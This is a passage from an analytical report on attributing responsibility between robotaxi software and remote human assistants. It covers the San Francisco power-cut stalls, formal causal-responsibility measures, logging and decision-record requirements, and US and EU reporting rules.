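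KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure seems to be a count of stops rather than cars. Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area, and they made 1,593 long stops, or about two per vehicle on average.

The consequences were still serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance, dispatched at 5:14 pm, that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car was in its way. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. City dispatchers trying to get Waymo to move the cars stuck in the first queue had to wait in a second one. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

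Waymo's managers had made the choices that produced the queue, though no one chose to leave a car in front of that ambulance. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment and was refining them to match its current scale. A check that delays one car by a few seconds matters little when requests are scattered across a city and a day, but the delays grow when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

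The managers could also have acted sooner that day. Waymo detected some signal outages as early as noon, almost six hours before it suspended its service. It began bringing cars back at about 3 pm, but only because its own facilities had lost power. Suspending the service didn't clear the streets immediately, and the city received most of its reports about stuck cars between 6 and 8 pm. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which suggests it could have had one before.

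A shortage of answers may not fully explain the jams. Soon after the outage, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars may also have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo may have handled the requests in a poor order. Order could matter because some robotaxis were blocking others, and an answer to the second car in a line is useless until the first one moves. Waymo's account confirms the backlog but does not address either suggestion.

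The surge in requests that Waymo describes can't explain one of the stops, because firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic there more than two hours before the surge. Waymo keeps the times and places of individual stops confidential, so the public can't tell whether the car that delayed the ambulance was waiting for an answer or had stopped for some other reason. The city documented at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved a Waymo car themselves, while Waymo says it knows of two.

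SFMTA argues that preparing for the next emergency matters more than "precise attribution". That is sensible for a city with a history of earthquakes, but the right preparation depends partly on what went wrong. For example, adding remote assistants would shorten a queue of cars waiting for help, but it wouldn't fix a car that rejects their advice.

At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and took "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". According to SFCTA, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. KQED reports that Waymo has 70 remote assistants for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. The number who were answering requests from San Francisco that evening is not public.

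### The four questions applied to each case

The last column of the table lists what each company has faced or accepted so far, which is not the same as legal liability.

| Case | Whose input changed the outcome? | Who could have chosen otherwise? | Whom does the record identify? | Who has answered for it so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin school bus | Probably the remote assistant's, unless the car would have moved anyway | The assistant, if the picture was good enough; Waymo's managers, by keeping cars away from school buses | An unnamed assistant in Michigan | Waymo, with a recall and citations for the passings as a group |
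| Tesla crashes | The remote driver's | The remote driver, if the obstacle was visible; Tesla's managers, by sending staff to the car | A remote driver, in some reports only in the narrative | Tesla, so far only by reporting the crashes |
| Cruise dragging | The software's | Cruise's engineers, in advance | The software; what remote staff saw is unknown | Cruise, which had its driverless permits suspended |
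| San Francisco power cut | No single answer; the rule that cars must wait, combined with too few timely answers | Waymo's managers, by changing the rule or suspending service earlier | No individual | Waymo, with an apology and changes to its system |

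## How can each party's share in a decision be measured?

Researchers measure a party's share in a decision in two main ways. One scores each input to a single event, such as a car crossing an intersection, by how close that input came to being decisive. The other averages over many decisions and measures how much of the outcome could not be predicted from the machine's output alone.

### When either input would have been enough

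The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an input caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without that input. Interventions that change the outcome, such as the commands of Tesla's remote drivers, pass this test.

The test of whether a decision would have changed without a party's input fails when either of two inputs would have been enough. Suppose a car may cross an intersection if its software rates the way as clear or if a remote assistant says "go", and both happen. The car would still have crossed with only one of these inputs, so neither passes the test, although nothing else made the car move. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election won 11–0, in which no single vote made a difference.

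A related problem arises when one input causes an outcome that another was about to cause. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, though she plainly broke the bottle. In the delivery robot's case, the click likewise sent the robot into the concrete a few seconds before the timer would have.

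Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the test by running it under changed circumstances. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. An input is then an *actual cause* if it meets three conditions:

1. The input and the outcome both really happened.
2. There is some way of setting the other variables, perhaps differently from how they were, so that changing the input changes the outcome. As a safeguard, the real input must still produce the outcome under those settings, even when the steps in between go back to their real values.
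3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (Suzy's throwing and sneezing is not a cause, because the throw is enough.)

In the robot's case, the click either arrives or doesn't. With the timer switched off, the robot moves only if the click arrives, so the click is an actual cause. With no click, whether the robot moves depends on the timer. But the timer never actually ran out, and if that fact is restored, the robot stays put, so the timer fails the safeguard. The click therefore caused the robot to move, even though the robot would have moved without it. An investigator who reports only one of these findings will mislead people.

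### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, so a vote for the winner is as much a cause in an 11–0 election as in a 6–5 one. Chockler and Halpern add a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before an input would change the outcome. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each vote scores 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each winning vote scores 1.

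A car that takes input from both its software and a person could be designed in two ways. In the first design, the car needs a "go" from both. When both give it, either could have stopped the car alone by changing its answer, so k is 0 and each scores 1. In the second design, one "go" is enough. When both give it, one party's answer would matter only if the other's changed, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2. When neither gives a "go", each scores 1/2 in the first design and 1 in the second.

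| Design | Answers | Result | Software's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must say "go" | Both say "go" | Car goes | 1 | 1 |
| Both must say "go" | Both refuse | Car stays | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either is enough | Both say "go" | Car goes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either is enough | Both refuse | Car stays | 1 | 1 |

These scores are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 2 in the first row and 1 in the second, and a person's score of 1 does not leave 0 for the software. Du and Chen (2026) use the same degree in *Audita*, a system for tracing accidents among groups of robots, AI planners and human supervisors, and warn that the results "need not sum to one". Readers will probably still take them for shares. Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants in total for *Who's to Blame?*, and in the third, blaming one party more meant blaming the other less.

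Those who do want shares can use the *Shapley value* from game theory. The parties are added to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and each party's share is the fraction of orders in which adding it makes the group able to bring about the outcome. The shares always add up to 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) shows the advantage of this method with three players, where the third can bring about a result together with either of the others. A score based on the smallest successful group gives all three 1/2, even though the third player belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value gives the third player 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the approach to systems that involve chance.

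But the Shapley value gives the software and the person 1/2 each in both car designs, so it doesn't distinguish a required approval from a redundant one. It is suitable for dividing a bill, but the degree of responsibility is more useful for finding out whether the approval mattered.

Neither number depends on what the person knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible, or should have thought possible, before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the rest have 0, but each has blame 1/10. Similarly, if an assistant says "go" without knowing which of the two equally likely designs the car has, and the software also outputs "go", the assistant's blame for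 the crossing is 3/4, the average of the responsibilities under the two designs, 1 and 1/2.

### Averaging over many decisions

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that 1/(k+1) only looks back at one known event. Someone designing a system needs to know how much the person will contribute on average. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has 0. The formula is:

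human share = H(Z | M) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action the system finally takes, and H(Z) is the uncertainty about it beforehand. M stands for everything the machine measured, concluded and selected, and H(Z | M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows all of that. If the machine's output settles the action, the person's share is 0. If the action has nothing to do with the machine's output, the share is 1. (When the machine gives one classification Y and the person makes one choice X, the top line becomes H(X,Y) − H(Y). Several of the team's later papers misprint the last term as H(X).)

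Suppose a machine proposes one of two equally likely actions, and the person reverses 1 proposal in 100 at random. The final action is still equally likely to be either, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the proposal, the remaining uncertainty is 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.08 bits. The person's share is therefore about 8 percent. The same calculation for other rates of reversal shows how the measure behaves:

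| Proposals the person reverses | Human share |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 |
| Half | 1 |
| All | 0 |

The share differs from the percentage of outcomes the person changed. It also doesn't measure whether the reversals were correct, so someone who tosses a coin each time gets the maximum score. In the last row, a person who reverses every proposal changes every outcome but scores 0, because anyone who knows the proposal can predict the result. Douer and Meyer mostly apply the formula to a rational person with some independent information, for whom these cases don't arise. With real staff, an investigator should check how many reversals there were and how many were correct before relying on the share.

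A rational person's share depends mainly on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. In the example of an automated weapon under human supervision, the person's share falls below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets. It rises again if the person and the machine's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse, because the person then has reason to rely less on even an excellent machine.

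Douer and Meyer also find that, if one ignores time pressure, the share is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless someone stops it, because the person has the same information and the final say either way. Treating the two arrangements alike may be acceptable for an average, but it hides the difference between levels five and six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which determines what happens when nobody answers. The formula also assumes that the system's behaviour is stable, but robotaxi companies keep updating their software.

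### Measured and felt contributions

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the formula on people. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged from a rectangle's height whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automatic aid's verdict. Half did an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Everyone did 100 trials with an accurate aid and 100 with a less accurate one. In a second experiment, 30 more students did the hard version with two accurate aids, one of which gave many false alarms because it was set to miss almost no defects. The students also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

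| Task | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predictions assume that people make the best possible use of the aid. Measured and felt contributions had a correlation of 0.94, but that figure compares only six group averages, so it doesn't show that any one student judged their own part well. The students' ratings also depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on what they had contributed.

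The largest gap between prediction and behaviour came when students had a hard task and an accurate aid. They took almost four times the share of the decision that they should have, and did worse than if they had just followed the aid. A company that increases its staff's share to prove they have real control could therefore end up with worse decisions.

People who only watch judge a worker's contribution differently from the worker. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the hard task with 30 pairs of students, in which one worked and the other watched. The workers rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the less accurate aid and 2.5 with the accurate one. The observers rated the workers' contribution at 4.2 and 3.1, so the observers allowed too little for the difference between the aids.

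Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a wider gap at an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, an operator starts a wash. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly reports a full tank as empty, and the wash ruins the milk. Since about 99.98 percent of alerts are correct and checking a tank takes 15 minutes, the cheapest policy is to obey every alert, even a suspicious one, so the operator's calculated share is 0. The researchers described to staff a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator rated that operator's responsibility as low, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager all held the operator fully responsible. Only one person in each job gave a rating, so these results are mainly illustrative.

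It is less clear whether people generally blame humans more than machines. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about one party telling another to hack bank accounts. They blamed the human more than the AI, whichever gave the instruction. Meier and colleagues, however, found that blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether that party was human.

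### Errors the machine never asked about

Sometimes a system doesn't request human help when it should. To account for this, *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) compares the system with a reference policy under which a person makes every decision. The system's blameworthiness is how much more likely it makes a bad outcome than that policy would, with a discount if it also saves effort.

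Under one approach, responsibility for a single error depends on whether the machine asked for help. If it did, the person who decided is responsible. If it didn't, the machine and whoever designed the rule for asking are responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake.

One test of this method used chest X-rays. A weak model diagnosed pneumonia when it was confident and passed the other cases to a stronger model, which stood in for a doctor. Of the 158 errors, only 2 were in cases the weak model had passed on. The stronger model would have avoided 73 of the other 156 and made the same error in the remaining 83. The method therefore attributes all 156 to the weak model and its designers. Because no real doctor took part, these numbers only illustrate how the method works.

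The 83 errors are the debatable ones, since asking would not have helped. Qi and colleagues admit that this may seem counterintuitive but argue that a responsible AI should always consider whether to ask. That is a sensible rule for how machines should behave, though not a finding about causes. Under it, Waymo's software and its designers would be responsible for the cars in Phoenix that drove past closure signs without recognising them, whether or not a remote assistant would have done better. The other half of the rule is harder to accept, because the assistant alone would be responsible for the wrong answer in Austin, however poor the picture or the question was.

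### The result depends on the model

An investigator can change a score by describing the same event differently. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that an input can be a cause in one model but not in a very similar one. Suppose a model of the robot omits whether the timer ran out and includes only the rule that the robot moves if there is a click or a working timer. The timer then becomes a cause, with a score of 1/2. The click's score also depends on which alternatives the model includes. It is 1/2 if the alternative to "yes" is silence, but 1 if the model includes the "no" button, because "no" would have sent the robot back.

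Scores based on information have a similar weakness. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) examines a score that estimates the human contribution to AI-assisted articles from how predictable the human's input makes the text. The same articles averaged 85 percent or 15 percent human, depending on whether the evaluator saw the full prompt or only what the user had typed.

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock reply that judgements about causes can be partly subjective without causation itself being completely subjective. A formal model also makes the disagreement explicit, since the parties can argue about whether the "no" button belongs in it. For software, the parties can also test the model. Du and Chen rerun the recorded events without the suspected cause and report it only if the risk of harm falls. This works well for the machine's part, provided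 the software runs the same way twice, but nobody can rerun a remote assistant's glance at a screen.

Another problem is that the but-for test counts inaction as a cause. If someone doesn't press a button that would have stopped the car, that omission is a cause, but so is the silence of a passer-by who could have shouted. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate and a veto to a switch. In their view, a watcher who leaves the switch alone makes no causal difference to the outcome, although careful watching still has value because it would have stopped a bad outcome. Du and Chen do count a missing stop command as a possible cause, but only if someone had a duty to send it.

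Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers a more general refinement, in which the definition of a cause takes account of what is normal or typical. This excludes the passer-by, but the score then depends partly on a judgement about how people should behave. For remote assistants, written job instructions could supply much of that judgement, so an investigator can establish their duties before calculating the score.

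### A low share and the duty to check

Someone who approves every proposal without looking has a share of 0, and so does someone who checks each proposal carefully and finds that the machine is always right. A low share therefore can't excuse anyone from a duty to check, because neglecting the duty is one way to get a low share.

Douer and Meyer separate *role responsibility*, the duties a person has to answer for, from *causal responsibility*, which their formula measures. They worry that companies keep people in the loop who can contribute almost nothing, and that these people then take the blame. Comparing the predicted share with the measured one helps show whether the fault lies with the person or with the design of the job. An inspector who could have contributed 47 percent but contributed nothing was probably not doing the job. If the predicted share was 0, the person had nothing useful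 to add, and whoever designed the job is at fault.

However, the best possible share depends on the consequences of a mistake. An operator at the dairy who suspects a false alert should still obey it, because the tank is almost certainly empty and a wrong wash costs only about 5,000 shekels. By the dairy's figures, checking would become worthwhile if a wrong wash cost more than about 333,000 shekels. If a wrong wash could injure someone, the operator's best share would probably no longer be 0.

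A high score doesn't prove fault either. Du and Chen describe an insider who sets a machine to issue a harmful command whenever a message from an innocent colleague arrives. The colleague's message passes the but-for test and scores 1. Du and Chen therefore report duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as negligence law does, and leave the final judgement to people. Chockler and Halpern likewise say that moral responsibility also depends on intentions and on what else the person could have done. Under Du and Chen's scheme, a remote assistant who clicked "yes" without looking at the robot's photograph breached a duty to look, but the breach didn't cause the harm if the photograph was too dark to show that the concrete was wet.

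## What must be recorded to show who decided?

An investigator can check whether the delivery robot's photograph was too dark to show the wet concrete only if the company kept the photograph. Much of what outsiders still don't know about the Austin and San Francisco incidents also depends on evidence that either nobody stored or the company storing it has not released.

### One request, field by field

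The table lists the fields the robot's company would have needed in a full decision record of the request about the grey strip. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Dispute it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Times, from synchronised clocks | Request sent 14:02:07.0; photograph on screen 14:02:13.5; click 14:02:23.1; answer reaches robot 14:02:23.3; robot moves 14:02:23.9 | Did the answer come before the movement, and did the person have time to look? |
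| What the person saw | The photograph as the screen displayed it | Could anyone have seen that the concrete was wet? |
| Question, possible answers and default | "Is the surface ahead dry?"; "yes" or "no"; go after 20 seconds of silence | What did the person actually agree to? |
| Who answered | The person at the desk, as well as the login | Whose click was it? |
| The machine's own estimate and plan | "Probably dry"; on "yes", go; on "no", turn back; on silence, go at 14:02:27.0 | Did the answer change the outcome? |
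| What the machine did with the answer | Accepted it | Did the software overrule the person? |
| Versions | The robot's software, the assistant's screen layout and the written instructions in force | Had the company already fixed the fault, and what was the person's duty? |

The assistant had the photograph on screen for 9.6 seconds, long enough to look at it properly. If the log recorded only the times of the request and the click, the assistant would seem to have taken a slow 16.1 seconds, even though the request spent the first 6.5 seconds in a queue.

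Some of these figures are reliable only if the clocks agree. Suppose the office computer's clock is five seconds behind the robot's. A click logged at 14:02:23.1 then happened at 14:02:28.1 by the robot's clock, after the timer had run out and the robot had set off. The log entry would be the same, but the person would have had no effect on the outcome. The simplest protection is for the robot to record the answer's arrival in the same log as its movements, using its own clock. The 9.6 seconds between the display and the click would still be correct, because the office computer timed both.

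The machine's plan is the hardest field to fill because part of it describes things that never happened. The software has to record the plan just before the human's answer arrives, because plans change while a request is open, and Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests themselves during the wait. The software also has to record what the machine would do after each possible answer, and what it would do if none came, because the score for the human's answer depends on whether the investigator compares it with getting no answer or with getting a "no". In Austin, such a record would show whether the Waymo car was about to pass the school bus anyway.

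A copy of the remote assistant's screen is better evidence of what they could see than the original camera footage, because a small window or a compressed image can hide what the camera recorded. But the copy doesn't prove that they looked, a problem that Cruise's investigators also faced.

### What the companies keep

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how they log, audit and review remote assistance. All seven said they keep logs, but most answered in only a few sentences.

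Aurora explains most clearly how to record which remote assistant responded. Interiano writes that the company starts recording as soon as a remote assistant opens the tool, and links the session to that person's unique user ID. If a truck crashes while a session is active, Aurora's safety organisation must analyse the crash. As worded, that rule would not cover a crash a minute after the session closed, even if bad advice had caused it.

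May Mobility records every proposal from an assistant in the vehicle's own log, which should make it easier to tell when the proposal came in the sequence of the vehicle's actions. May Mobility's letter says that the company doesn't keep the raw data streamed to the assistant after the session ends, but it does record assistants' screens throughout their shifts, for training and to improve its operations. A recording of what the assistant saw may therefore survive, but it's unclear for how long, because the company permanently deletes its logs and data after unspecified retention periods.

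Tesla says it logs all remote actions, and Zoox says it logs all of its assistants' inputs. Read narrowly, both statements cover only the human's side of the exchange. In the Austin case, a log of the assistant's answer, "No", would have been almost useless without the question. Waymo evidently records the prompt as well, since the NTSB could quote it. Waymo also measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, so it must know when each answer came and have some way to judge whether it was right.

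Motional logs its remote interactions and keeps the logs under a retention policy, again without stating for how long. Its cars send a proposed plan with each request, so a log of the whole exchange would show what the software had planned to do. Nuro promises only "detailed logging and review processes" that allow it to analyse every remote interaction.

Several companies protect the login better than the robot's company did. Tesla and Waymo both require a hardware security device as well as a password. That makes it harder to use a colleague's account, but it wouldn't stop someone from taking over after the colleague had signed in and walked away.

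None of the seven companies mentions recording whether the ADS accepted an answer, or what it would have done without one. They may log both, since a public letter to a senator might leave out technical details. But these records would support the companies' central claim that the ADS decides for itself what to do with advice, so a company that had them would have good reason to mention them.

### Recorders that the law requires

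*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the machine's internal status so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

Remote assistance needs a recorder in the assistant's office as well as one in the car. An aircraft's recorder is on board with the pilots and instruments, but a remote assistant may be a thousand miles from the car. The car's recorder can store the question the car sent and the answer it received, but not what was on the assistant's screen or who was at the desk.

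Many cars already carry an *event data recorder* (EDR), which saves a short stretch of data around a crash. The EU's rules for EDRs cover data on the anti-lock brakes, the change of speed and the air bag warning lamp. These data show what the car did but not who was driving it. An EDR is also of little use for incidents without a serious impact. It continuously updates readings in temporary memory and saves them only when something triggers it. It would save nothing when a car passes a school bus without touching anything, and Tesla's 2 mph bump against a tree stump was probably too gentle to trigger one.

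Regulators have designed a second recorder, the *data storage system for automated driving*, to show when the automation was driving. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires vehicles to have this storage system so that safety-relevant data are available for oversight (UN News, 2026).

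The recording requirements took a long time to settle. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), a summary of a February meeting, says the experts put off deciding what event data recorder requirements automated vehicles should meet, because these recorders overlap with the data storage systems for automated driving. They also had not decided whether the storage must withstand fire, as a flight recorder does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final text, UN Regulation No. 185, still included changes to the data recording specifications in June.

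Under the guidance that the experts drafted in April, the recorder logs time-stamped events. GlobalAutoRegs lists examples, including switching automated driving on or off and leaving the conditions the system was designed for. This should work well for remote driving, because when a remote driver takes over the steering, the ADS stops performing that part of the task and the recorder should show the change.

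Remote assistance is harder to capture in this way because the ADS drives throughout. In Austin, a log of such events would show that the ADS was on before the question, during the wait and while the car passed the bus. The log would be accurate but would not show who decided. To show that, it would also have to include the request and the reply. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters still listed remote assistance as an outstanding item earlier in 2026.

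Camera images would help more. The experts agreed to make them mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Fourteen seconds could cover a whole exchange with a remote assistant, but not a request that waited in a queue. The images would come from the car's cameras and may differ from what the assistant saw. A wrong answer from the assistant may also not trigger a recording if it causes no collision.

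The UN regulation doesn't bind the United States, where all the robotaxi incidents described so far took place.

### What a US crash report contains

The nearest American equivalent to a public decision record is the crash report that NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires from companies. A company must report certain crashes if the ADS was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. It must report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, within five days of learning about them, and less serious ones in a monthly report.

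The order covers only crashes, defined as physical impacts that cause or allegedly cause damage, injury or death. The data therefore includes crashes involving Tesla's remote drivers, but not the wrong answer in Austin or the queue in San Francisco. Some commenters asked for wider reporting, but NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

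One field on the form records the type of driver or operator, with entries that include a consumer, someone in the vehicle, someone remote, both in-vehicle and remote operators, or nobody. NHTSA's guide to the data fields, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), defines "Remote" as a person outside the vehicle who is "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance". The same code therefore covers a remote driver who steers into a fence, an assistant who gives a wrong answer, and an assistant who was available but whom the car never contacted.

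The field's general description adds to the confusion because it refers to the person responsible for operating the vehicle, for fallback operation or for any part of the dynamic driving task. Under SAE's definitions, a remote assistant performs no part of that task. One company could reasonably enter "Remote" and another "None" for the same arrangement.

Another field records the highest level of automation used during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. This helps explain how Tesla could report its automated system as engaged during crashes that a remote driver caused. An ADS in use 20 seconds before impact counts as engaged, even if a person was steering when the car hit something. Anyone who reads only that field will attribute the person's mistake to the software.

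According to Electrek, Tesla's report on the Houston crash of May 2026 was the first of its 22 ADS crash reports up to then to use the "Remote" code, and the other 21 either left the field blank or listed someone in the vehicle. In two of those 21 crashes, a remote driver was steering while a safety monitor was on board, a combination for which the form has a code. In those two reports, only the written narrative showed that the driver was remote.

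Until May 2026 the public couldn't read those narratives. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. The agency withholds this information until its chief counsel has ruled on the claim, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Tesla was the only ADS operator to fully redact every narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. When Tesla released all 17, they showed that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, so the redactions had also hidden evidence in the company's favour.

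Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. Tesla's reports support that view, partly because the narratives are needed to check the coded fields. In a June 2026 report from Austin, Tesla wrote in the narrative that its car came to a stop but coded the car as "Backing".

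NHTSA could fix part of the problem without exposing trade secrets by adding separate codes for driving, advising and standing by, and a yes-or-no field for whether the car had requested help in the last 30 seconds. The agency has left the order unchanged for now but plans to turn it into a regulation, and could make these changes then.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs from a much wider range of systems. Under Article 12, *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

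For most systems, Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but it doesn't list what the logs must contain. A company could meet those aims with a log that leaves out what a human reviewer saw.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Unlike the American crash form, this small decision record identifies the people involved, but it does not show how long they took or whether they disagreed with the system's result.

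These duties would have little effect on robotaxis, because the Act leaves the requirements for vehicles mostly to the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws. The duties also have not started to apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

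### When the company under scrutiny holds the logs

The company under investigation usually owns the record, so even when the record is complete, an outsider has to trust that nobody has edited or omitted an entry. Waymo, for example, told Markey in a letter that it stores its remote assistance records in "proprietary databases".

A cryptographic audit ledger can reduce the need to trust the company that keeps the records. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone later changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The company could recalculate all of them to hide the change, so an outside body needs to hold a recent code for comparison. Even then, the ledger shows only that nobody has changed the earlier entries since the outside body received that code. It can't show that the entries were true or that the company logged everything it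 should have.

Commenters suggested ledgers of this kind to NHTSA, along with real-time checks by third parties. The agency replied in its 2026 notice that these would be design standards, which fall outside an order about reporting incidents. It added that verifying reports would delay them, and that it does its own investigations where necessary. The concern about delay is fair for checks made before a company files a report, but not for a ledger, which the software would write as events happen.

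Companies may also have little incentive to keep good records, because their duty to report a crash begins only when they learn of it. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than one without it because it learns of more of them. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when NTSB investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars, but its system wasn't designed to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants the duty to cover any company with the technical ability to detect a crash.

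Those Fords were ordinary cars with driver assistance. Robotaxi companies watch their fleets far more closely, but they may still be slow to notice an incident without a collision, such as the passes that cameras on Austin's school buses recorded. If a complaint arrives after a company has deleted the assistant's video, nobody can recover what the assistant saw.

Deletion is as much of a problem as tampering. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) justifies the five-day deadline partly by the risk that valuable information could be lost. The AI Act's six months is longer, but NTSB's Austin investigation has already lasted longer than that. Investigators can ask a company to preserve evidence once they know about an incident, but this doesn't help if the company discards the stream at the end of each session.

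The cost of storage is a weak reason for deleting video. Recording the screens of Waymo's 70 or so remote assistants around the clock would produce about 1,680 hours of video a day, or less than two terabytes at one gigabyte an hour. Privacy is a better reason, because the video shows passers-by who never agreed to be filmed. A company could address much of that concern by keeping only the seconds around each request and restricting who can watch them.

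The logs expose the assistants more than anyone else. May Mobility searches its database of interactions for individual performance data, counsels assistants whose decisions could have been better, and dismisses them if serious problems persist. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, until the person has retrained. Tesla uses software to check assistants for signs of inattention. These precautions are understandable in work that affects road safety, but they mean that safety records are also used for discipline.

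Recording assistants' names can distort the decisions being recorded. An assistant whose employer measures handling time has a reason to answer quickly, and one who fears losing certification has a reason to choose the answer that is easiest to defend. One solution is to store a code in place of the name and let only incident investigators match the two. Aurora's user IDs could work this way, although the company doesn't say they do. Aurora does say that it investigates human error partly to find faults in its own tools, and that employees can report fatigue or safety concerns without retaliation.

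Detailed logs can also protect an assistant. If the robot's photograph was too dark, the saved image is the best defence for the person who clicked "yes". But a log that tracks one worker second by second and records nothing about the managers tends to make the worker look responsible. So the record should also include how many requests were waiting, how many people were on duty, and who approved the rule that the robot goes ahead after 20 seconds without an answer.

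## How often do people intervene, and what must companies disclose?

Nobody outside the companies knows how often people help American robotaxis. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven operators for the figure, and none of them gave it. His office made this refusal the first finding of its report.

### What Markey asked and what the companies answered

Markey asked how often remote assistance sessions take place, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them lead to "human input that alters the vehicle's driving plan". The proportion matters more for attribution. If a company had given both figures, readers could have worked out roughly how often a person changed what a car did.

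Waymo says in its letter that it keeps detailed records of requests by city and time of day, which it uses to plan staffing. It gives two reasons for not publishing them. One is that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", because the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. The other is that the data are trade secrets and would give competitors "deep insights" into Waymo's engineering progress. These reasons are in tension, because if competitors could learn from the figures how fast the software is improving, the public could too.

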